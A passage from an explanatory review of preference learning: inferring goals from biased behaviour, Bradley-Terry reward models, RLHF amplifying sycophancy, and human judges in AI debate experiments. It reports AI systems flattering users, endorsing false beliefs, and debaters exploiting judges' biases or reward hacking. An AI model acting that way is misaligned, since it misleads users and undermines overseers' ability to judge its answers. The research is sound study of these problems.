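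An observer who knows about the halving must also know the effort to work out the correct benefit of 10. Otherwise, the behaviour shows only that half the benefit is 1 less than the effort. That fits an effort of 6 and a benefit of 10, but also an effort of 1 and no benefit, in which case the check is a waste of time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of a person's present bias, an observer usually can't tell from behaviour what would be best for that person without the bias.

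Choices made in advance can supply the missing fact. If the reviewer can commit today to a check tomorrow, the commitment is worth half the amount by which the benefit exceeds the effort. Records of commitments and ordinary checks would together be enough to work out both the benefit and the effort, provided that these are the same whether or not the reviewer commits in advance.

People also differ in whether they foresee their own bias. In Skalse and Abate's example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 one period later, and the benefit of 30 comes a period after that. A delay of t periods divides a value by 1 + t. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person joins but doesn't exercise, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, so looks like someone who doesn't care about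 fitness.

### Inferring beliefs, biases and goals together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) wrote a program that compares many explanations of a person's actions. Each explanation combines the person's goals, their beliefs, the strength of their present bias, whether they foresee that bias, and how noisy their choices are. The program starts with a broad range of combinations, calculates how likely the observed actions are under each one, and updates each combination's probability by Bayes' rule.

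One test of the method used invented people walking to lunch in a small grid. One walker heads towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The program infers that this person either chooses very erratically or prefers the café but gave in to temptation. Another walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. This could be a sophisticated person avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

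In a set of three walks, the same person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model that doesn't account for present bias infers a preference for doughnuts. The program gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the café, and 27 of 50 volunteers (54%) also thought the person preferred it. This is modest support, since an evenly split population could easily produce that result. The walker was invented and had no real goals, so the program's answer could be checked only against the volunteers' opinions. The program can also find only the kinds of bias that its designers thought to include.

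### Why behaviour can't settle it

It would be better if an observer could learn the bias from behaviour along with the goal, with no list of biases to start from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns goals into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation:

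p(R) = π

Suppose the observer knows π perfectly. At least three strange accounts fit it.

| Account | Goal | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for doing whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the most points |
| Anti-rational | −1 point for doing whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the fewest points |
| No goal | Every action scores 0 | Follows π whatever the goal is |

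The reviewer who never does the check might want to put it off, might want to do it but always do the opposite of what they want, or might want nothing at all. Watching for longer won't help, because the observer already knows what the reviewer would do in every situation.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. For any pair that fits, including the true one, adding an instruction to run the planner on the goal turns this program into a program for π. A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the three strange accounts. So the shortest program for each strange account is at most slightly longer than the one for the true account, however simple the true account is.

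A similar argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. An AI system that picked the wrong sign would work towards what the person wanted to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the true account is more complicated than the strange ones. They reason that a true account has to include much detail about human biases, such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favour the strange accounts. The proof assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest, but they would have to know that account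 first.

### Assumptions that would help

People reject the anti-rational account because they assume that others are mostly trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption and argue that it can't be learned from observation alone. An observer who assumes that people are roughly rational can rule out the anti-rational account, but not the one in which the reviewer loves delay. To rule that out too, the observer has to restrict the possible goals, for instance by assuming that people value checks only for their results.

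Another approach is to study people in tasks where their goal is known. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each planted error they catch presumably wants to catch them, so an employer can measure how the reviewer's behaviour departs from the best way of doing so. These measurements help infer goals in ordinary work only if the same biases apply there.

Looking at how a person reached a decision could also help reveal their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, assuming its variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

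The simplest way to learn a person's goals is to ask them. A reviewer who says "I keep meaning to do that check" has given good evidence that they don't want to put it off. But treating such statements as honest and well informed is another normative assumption, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

The choice of assumption matters even more when the AI system can influence the person. A system that assumes people like everything they buy will infer that they like whatever a manipulative advertisement has persuaded them to buy. It may then score best by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

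### Learning biases from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two of these assumptions on simulated people. They moved around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others had a present bias, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version.

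Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how each kind of person planned. In one version, they gave it the true goals for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks. In another, they gave it no goals but first trained it to imitate a perfectly rational planner, which built in an initial assumption that people are roughly rational. They then measured how much of the available reward someone could obtain by pursuing the inferred goals.

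Averaged over the 12 kinds of person, the network recovered about 90% of the reward when it had some known goals and 86% when it started from a model of a rational person. Networks that used a fixed model of the person instead of learning the bias did worse, recovering 80% with a noisily rational model and 67% with a perfectly rational one.

However, a neural network plans only approximately. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning biases, but in their results that seems to depend on the person. The exact calculation also did very well when the person had a present bias but no noise. When the person was noisy but otherwise rational, it recovered only 9%. Its average was 72%, well below that of the learned planners.

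### When mistakes reveal more

A bias can help an observer infer a person's goals if the observer understands the bias. A perfectly rational reviewer rejects an output whether rejecting is better by 1 or by 2, so the choice doesn't show how much the reviewer cares. A reviewer who follows the logit rule rejects more often when the difference is 2 than when it is 1, so an observer who knows the rule's parameter λ can work out the difference from the rejection rate.

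Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that systematic biases can be informative about a person's goals. They simulated drivers who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their goals. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the group's behaviour revealed about half of what there was to learn. In small randomly generated problems, all but one of the biases tested made inference more accurate at some strength, though often less accurate at others.

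These benefits require the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, the inferred goals could be worse than an initial guess that ignored the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better. Suppose the reviewer gives later outcomes 60% of their weight, so the check is worth −6 + 6 = 0 and the reviewer does it on half of all days. The true benefit is 10, but an observer who assumes a weight of 50% will infer 12, and one who assumes no bias will infer 6. All of these results come from simulations, where the researchers knew the true goals and could choose the bias.

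### Which errors are harmless

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an error harmless if an observer with unlimited data would still correctly rank every possible way of acting.

By this standard, an observer who uses the logit rule can safely be wrong about λ. If the observer assumes 0.5 when λ is really 1, every inferred difference in value doubles and the ranking stays the same. This holds only if λ is the same for all of a person's choices. If λ falls at the end of a shift, the ranking can be wrong.

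Under a weaker standard, the inferred goals only have to lead to the right actions. The logit rule meets this standard as long as the best action is always the most likely one, even if λ varies over the day. Under present bias, it fails even this standard, because the reviewer usually skips a check that is worth doing. A model that assumes perfect rationality meets either standard only if the reviewer makes no errors.

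*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can produce inferred goals almost unrelated to the true ones. A tiny error about how the world responds to the person's actions can do the same.

For example, suppose someone values tomorrow at 99% of today. For them, gaining 1,000,000 today and losing 1,010,101 tomorrow cancel out, so adding both to their goals would not change their behaviour. To someone who values tomorrow at 98% of today, the same pair is worth about 10,000, which could outweigh everything else. The theorem guarantees only that some goals cause this problem, and human goals probably don't contain huge gains and losses that happen to cancel. An observer who could justify ruling out such goals might avoid the problem.

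### People who are still learning

All of these methods assume that how people choose stays the same, but someone who has just started overseeing a new system is still learning how. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person.

If the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can learn which choice is best by assuming it is whatever the person did last. The observer's total loss will be at most slightly larger than the person's own. But the observer is not guaranteed to learn anything more, such as how much worse the other choices are. For example, a reviewer who settles on one way of checking will behave the same way whether they think the alternatives are nearly as good or useless.

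An observer can learn more from someone who keeps making noisy choices even as their own estimates of the options' values become accurate. Such a person chooses more valuable options more often, so the observer can use the logit rule to convert frequencies into values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero if the person learns reasonably fast. Their bound on this error falls roughly tenfold with a hundred times as many observations. The guarantee requires the observer to know λ, begins only once the person has tried every option, and is weak for options the person rarely chooses. It also doesn't cover biases that persist despite experience, as present bias may.

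### Predicting choices and knowing goals

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Such a model could replace the crude logit rule as a description of how people choose, including their biases.

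But even a perfect version of Centaur would only give an observer π, which Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes the observer already has. The model might predict that the reviewer will skip the check on 73% of days without showing whether the reviewer would be glad if somebody else did the check. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can likewise predict every cigarette smoked by someone who wants to quit and still be wrong about what that person values.

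Shah and colleagues' simulations show how much the two can differ. The table gives their results for people with a present bias that they don't foresee. The researchers tested predictions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation that assumes rationality | 25% | 96% |
| Network with some known goals | 59% | 91% |
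| Network that starts from rationality | 62% | 88% |
| Network with neither | 71% | 3% |

The method that predicted actions best learned almost nothing about goals. The first row probably exaggerates the contrast, because several actions are often equally good, and a method that infers the goal perfectly can still predict the wrong action. Even so, the last row shows that the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem arises in practice when nothing in a flexible model favours a sensible explanation of the person's behaviour.

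A good predictive model could still help an observer who assumes, for example, that choices made in advance reflect people's goals better than choices made on the spot. The model could then estimate what the reviewer would choose in advance. Many psychology experiments also pay people for points, so the researchers have a good idea of the participants' goals and can measure their biases. But Dean and Neligh's estimates of κ did not carry over even from one reward to another, so biases measured in such experiments may be a poor guide to how someone reviews code.

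## Training AI systems on human comparisons

Developers of language models often learn what people want by asking evaluators to compare two answers to the same request. With this method, developers don't have to guess what the evaluator is trying to do, but they still need a model of how people choose.

In RLHF, the reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to score higher, then use its scores to train the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the language model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the highly rated answers more likely and the others less likely. The reward model scores many answers that no evaluator compared, so a mistake in how it measures quality can have wide effects.

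To get from comparisons to scores, developers normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the logit rule with two options:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r is an answer's score. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most likely. Developers usually fix λ at 1, which sets the units of the scores. If 75% of evaluators prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A should score ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more than B.

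The formula assumes that one number can sum up each answer and that only the difference between two numbers affects the choice. It therefore assumes that evaluators have no habit of picking the answer on the left. Using a single λ also assumes that equally important differences are equally easy to see, whether they are in an answer's layout or deep inside a proof. Under these assumptions, a nearly even split always means that the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

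### Close or hidden

Xing drops the assumption that every comparison works the same way. Each one has its own λ and its own default, a tendency to pick one answer whatever its value:

ln(odds of choosing A) = default + λ × (value of A − value of B)

"Value" means the judgment the evaluator would reach after considering all the relevant information. The equation's form comes from the theory of rational inattention, where λ is low when information is hard to acquire.

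If there is no default, 55% of evaluators choose A both when A is better by 0.2 and λ is 1, and when A is better by 2 and λ is 0.1. The usual formula gives both pairs the same small difference in score. In the second case, B might be code with a security hole that takes an hour to find. Most evaluators miss the hole, so the reward model learns to penalize it only slightly.

### When no set of scores fits

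Comparisons sometimes reveal that λ varies. If evaluators prefer A to B with log odds of 1 (73% of the time), and B to C with log odds of 1, a single set of scores can fit all three comparisons only if they prefer A to C with log odds of 2 (88%). More generally, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero, counting a step as negative when it goes from a less preferred answer to a more preferred one. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if this holds for every loop.

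Passing the test is only weak evidence that evaluators' judgments are unbiased. If evaluators like bullet points, every answer with bullet points gets the same bonus. The score differences around each loop of comparisons still add up to zero, so the test misses the bias and the bonus becomes part of the score.

Failing it doesn't prevent anyone from fitting scores, but the result can be more than slightly inaccurate. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. A could be correct but technical, B easy to read with one mistake, and C easy to read but full of mistakes. Evaluators can readily compare B with C, but struggle with any comparison that involves A. The table shows one version in which evaluators see each pair equally often.

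| Comparison | True difference | λ | Evaluators who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better answer in every comparison, but the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B, which contains a mistake, above A, which is correct. This happens because B's easy win over C raises its score more than two narrow wins raise A's. More votes in the same proportions would not change the ranking, and a developer who checked each majority would find nothing wrong.

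Real votes fail the loop test, but only slightly. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two language models. Xing analyzed 15,001 of these votes on 74 pairs of models, after leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. Loops that didn't add up accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. Forcing the votes into a single ranking lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit.

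This is stronger evidence against ranking models by a single score than it is for limited attention among voters. People ask different pairs of models different questions, so a model that wins on poems but loses on code can create loops even if every voter is careful. The result was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side, because chance would then produce as large a share of loops about 6% of the time.

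### Why more votes may not help

A developer might hope to estimate λ and the defaults from the votes as well. Xing shows that votes alone can't supply them. For any values and any λ, setting

default = observed log odds − λ × (value of A − value of B)

reproduces the votes exactly. The 55% preference for A, for instance, also fits a story in which A is worse by 1, λ is 1 and the default towards A is 1.2. If developers could rule out defaults, the majorities would show which answer in each pair is better, but still not by how much. A larger neural network doesn't help, because the information isn't in the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same kind of trouble for behaviour in general.

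Even when λ is known and there are no defaults, inattention greatly increases the number of votes a developer needs. If A is better by 1 and λ = 1, 73% of evaluators choose A, and a majority of 11 votes is right about 95% of the time. At λ = 0.1, only 52.5% choose A, and the same reliability takes about 1,080 votes. The lead over an even split is roughly a tenth as large, and random error in a percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so the developer needs about a hundred times as many. Collecting fewer, slower judgements can therefore be more efficient. If evaluators who spend ten times as long on each comparison raise λ from 0.1 to 0.5, each of their verdicts provides about as much information as 25 quick ones.

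Extra votes can do harm when the default favours the worse answer. If A is better but the default towards B is 0.2 and attention contributes only 0.1 towards A, most evaluators will choose B, and each additional vote will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Timing evaluators might help estimate how much two options differ. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times gave a little more. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Larger differences were also easier to see in this task, so the experiment can't show that response times would reveal a large difference that evaluators overlook. For example, someone who misses a security hole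 may answer quickly.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* diagnoses the problem without offering a way to set λ for each label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a second language model for that. The judge model estimates the probability D that a recorded preference reflects a cognitive bias, and the label's λ becomes

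λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which λ falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With the settings used on the larger of the two datasets, θ = 0.4 and k = 30, λ is 0.998 for a label with D = 0.2 and 0.002 for one with D = 0.6. The method therefore comes close to deleting every label that the judge rates as suspicious.

The two datasets, one with 205 multiple-choice questions and the other with about 30,000, are designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. Horter and colleagues turned each question into a choice between the right answer and a biased one. They simulated the preferences rather than collecting them from people, usually with three labels favoring the biased answer for every one favoring the right answer.

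| Biased labels per correct label | Right answers, λ fixed at 1 | Right answers, λ set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

These figures are for the larger dataset, where the language model scored 42% before any of this training. Other fixed values of λ did no better than 1, as expected, since a constant λ only changes the scale. On the smaller dataset, the method scored 49% and the fixed values about 10%, but the test had only 21 questions. Scores on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

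The size of the gain reflects the judge more than the evaluators. Since D depends on which answer the evaluator chose, two opposite labels on the same pair get very different weights. Three labels with D = 0.6 together have less than 1% of the weight of a single label with D = 0.2, so the judge in effect decides the outcome. The results by type of bias are consistent with this. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where it was close to guessing. The researchers had also used 20 marked examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically backwards, and reversed its scores there.

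Most comparisons in RLHF have no agreed answer, unlike textbook problems. If someone prefers the gentler of two reviews of their short story, that could be a bias, or it could be what they want from a review. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. Experts disagree even about those cases. Gigerenzer, for example, has objected to the Linda problem.

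A language model used to judge evaluators' labels can also be biased. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them more flattering and asked which version was better. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three leading language models of the day chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A model with this bias might discount the labels of evaluators who preferred a blunt answer.

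Another approach still relies on the person's judgment but tries to raise λ. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn how someone wants a task done, such as carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. Its model has a separate λ for each aspect of the task, because a person watching a laptop on the table may overlook how close the robot is to people. The robot identifies which aspects its earlier lessons covered poorly, shows the person two movements that differ in one of them, and explains what to focus on. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved how well the robot recovered the person's preferences. The method needs a list of the aspects that could matter, which is easier to write for carrying coffee than for judging an essay.

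### How a slight lean becomes a trait

Random mistakes by evaluators mostly slow learning down. A steady lean does more damage, because the training step looks for whatever scores well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what users believe even when they are wrong. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalises moving far from the original system. Its solution is

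new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(s × score)

where s is the strength of the training, meaning how far it may move the system in pursuit of a higher score.

Suppose a system initially endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and evaluators choose answers that agree with the user over answers that correct the mistake 55% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction, and each unit of s multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2).

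| Strength of training (s) | Answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Nobody in this example wanted a system that nearly always agrees, and no single evaluator did anything very wrong. Real training only approximates the formula, and real answers differ in many ways besides agreement. The same arithmetic helps users when evaluators slightly prefer answers that correct them, because training then produces a system that usually does so.

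Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less on the others. The reward models therefore favoured corrections on most questions, but a system can learn to agree with users' mistakes on some kinds of question while learning to correct them on others.

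Evaluators may favor sycophantic answers partly because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own requests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

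The company had tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions. Trials that measure approval are poorly suited to detecting faults caused by training on approval.

The evidence on how much people like being agreed with is less clear than this episode suggests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the system more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave about 400 people one of four versions of the same chatbot, which differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic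 version 9%. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as answers went from critical to affirming, then fell once the flattery became obvious.

These results suggest that people lower their ratings for being corrected more than they raise them for effusive praise. A system trained on those ratings would then learn to agree in mild, plausible ways, which are harder to notice than open flattery. Training on human approval can also make people more likely to approve wrong answers.

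### Correcting one error can feed another

Training can also introduce these biases. In a sample of preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list. Reward models trained on the full data preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of test pairs. Across five such features, including length and jargon, the correlation was 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently learned to treat weak patterns in the data as signs of quality. A model can therefore learn to favor length even from a careful evaluator's labels, if good answers happen to be long.

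Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now curate their data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a short correct answer or a padded version of it. An older model favoured the padded answer. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure".

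The two faults interact. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every word fragment it produced. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (word fragments) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

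The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen only that the answers were shorter. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words, and the reward model gave them no credit. The same training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

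Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained system's own answers, because the reward model's scores on a fixed set of comparisons can be the same in both cases. This only works for faults that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI's checks before releasing its flattering update, for example, included no test for sycophancy.

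## Helping people judge AI systems that know more than they do

Evaluators can tell whether an answer is long or flattering more easily than whether it is right, especially when the AI system knows the subject better than they do. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. These methods share the premise that a person with limited knowledge can recognise the better answer with the right help.

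### Two AI systems and a judge

The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes two AI systems arguing with each other to help a human judge choose a good answer to a problem that people find hard to evaluate alone.

Suppose one system says that a long program is safe and another says it isn't. The judge doesn't have to read the whole program, because the second system can point to the line it considers dangerous. The two then argue about that line until they reach a question the judge can answer. Some versions of debate make this narrowing explicit. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes recursive debates, in which the debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems. The hope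 is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that a system trained to win will learn to be honest.

If judges have predictable biases, a system trained to win debates may learn to exploit them. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell argued that whether debate works therefore depends largely on people, and that researchers should test it on people without waiting for better AI. People could play the debaters as well as the judge. Most later experiments have used language models as the debaters, but whether debate works still depends largely on the judge.

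### An adviser that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simpler kinds of help in a situation closer to everyday use of AI, where the system is usually right and people know it. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once unaided, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. When asked directly, the chatbot was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, but people knew only that it was right most of the time.

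Consulting the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying its answers would have given 75%. People correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions the chatbot got wrong, which implies that they got about 82% of the others right. Per 1,000 questions, they corrected about 94 of the chatbot's mistakes but got about 134 wrong that it had answered correctly. The 38% slightly overstates their ability to correct the chatbot, because in 20 of the 72 cases it argued for the right answer once the person started asking questions. In 40 others, people caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from what it told them.

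Half the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned analysis found no reliable benefit. They did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. That analysis was unplanned, but its result fits the finding that people who had seen both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer.

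In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better tools. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to research when checking its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with these suggestions and 74% without them. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers were also right 73% of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

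After researching GPT-4's answers online, people were on average more confident in them, including the wrong ones, even when they were paid $15 for each correct answer. A Bayesian's confidence in a wrong answer should fall on average after useful research and stay the same after useless research. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, and suggest that people became surer of GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in its argument. The web pages people read may also have misled them, if GPT-4 had learned its mistakes from the same pages.

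Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about today's systems. Catching the chatbot in a contradiction, the main method that worked, has probably become harder.

### Knowing when to copy

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered exam questions and questions about long texts better than the model alone or people without its help. The researchers suggested that questioning the model carefully had helped.

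Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

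A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone detecting a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person would guess the rest and score about 48%. Copying the model on the rest raises this to 72%. But if the model's 60% includes every question the person knows, the strategy scores 60%, the same as the model alone, so the advantage disappears as models improve.

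The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations. The same pattern did not appear for the questions about long texts, so Bowman's result for those questions still needs another explanation.

### Judges who heard both sides

Debate has done better in experiments that gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Debate helped human judges substantially, but they had no prior opinion about the story, whereas overseers often have one about the question they are judging.

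In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser left it at about 60%. Both groups improved by about 7 percentage points with debate. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views but only 5 among sceptics, which could be due to chance.

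Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. Each person judged a single case. In the main group, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. A single adviser, again right half the time, made no significant difference. The main group started unusually low, and random guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, so the gain probably overstates the effect of debate. Two more groups read debates and then discussed them. Across all three groups, about 320 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which still left judges wrong about four times in ten.

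Judges' verdicts depend on how debaters argue as well as on whether they are right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories. When one side argued in a style designed to exploit a common bias, verdicts shifted towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so an untrained debater might shift verdicts less.

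Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That difference is less convincing because the study used only four stories. Within each story the same side always spoke first, so two of the stories may have been easier.

None of these experiments trained debaters against human judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training with a weaker AI system as the judge. It reports a benefit from debate, but predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A system trained against human judges could therefore be more misleading than any debater the judges in these experiments faced.

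### How often the adviser is wrong

The encouraging and discouraging results mostly come from different comparisons. The table shows Carro's main debate group and Recchia's first study, in which people who read both arguments could also question the chatbot.

| Experiment | Single adviser right (also the score for always copying it) | Judges with the adviser | Judges who heard both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
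| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 69% | 73% |
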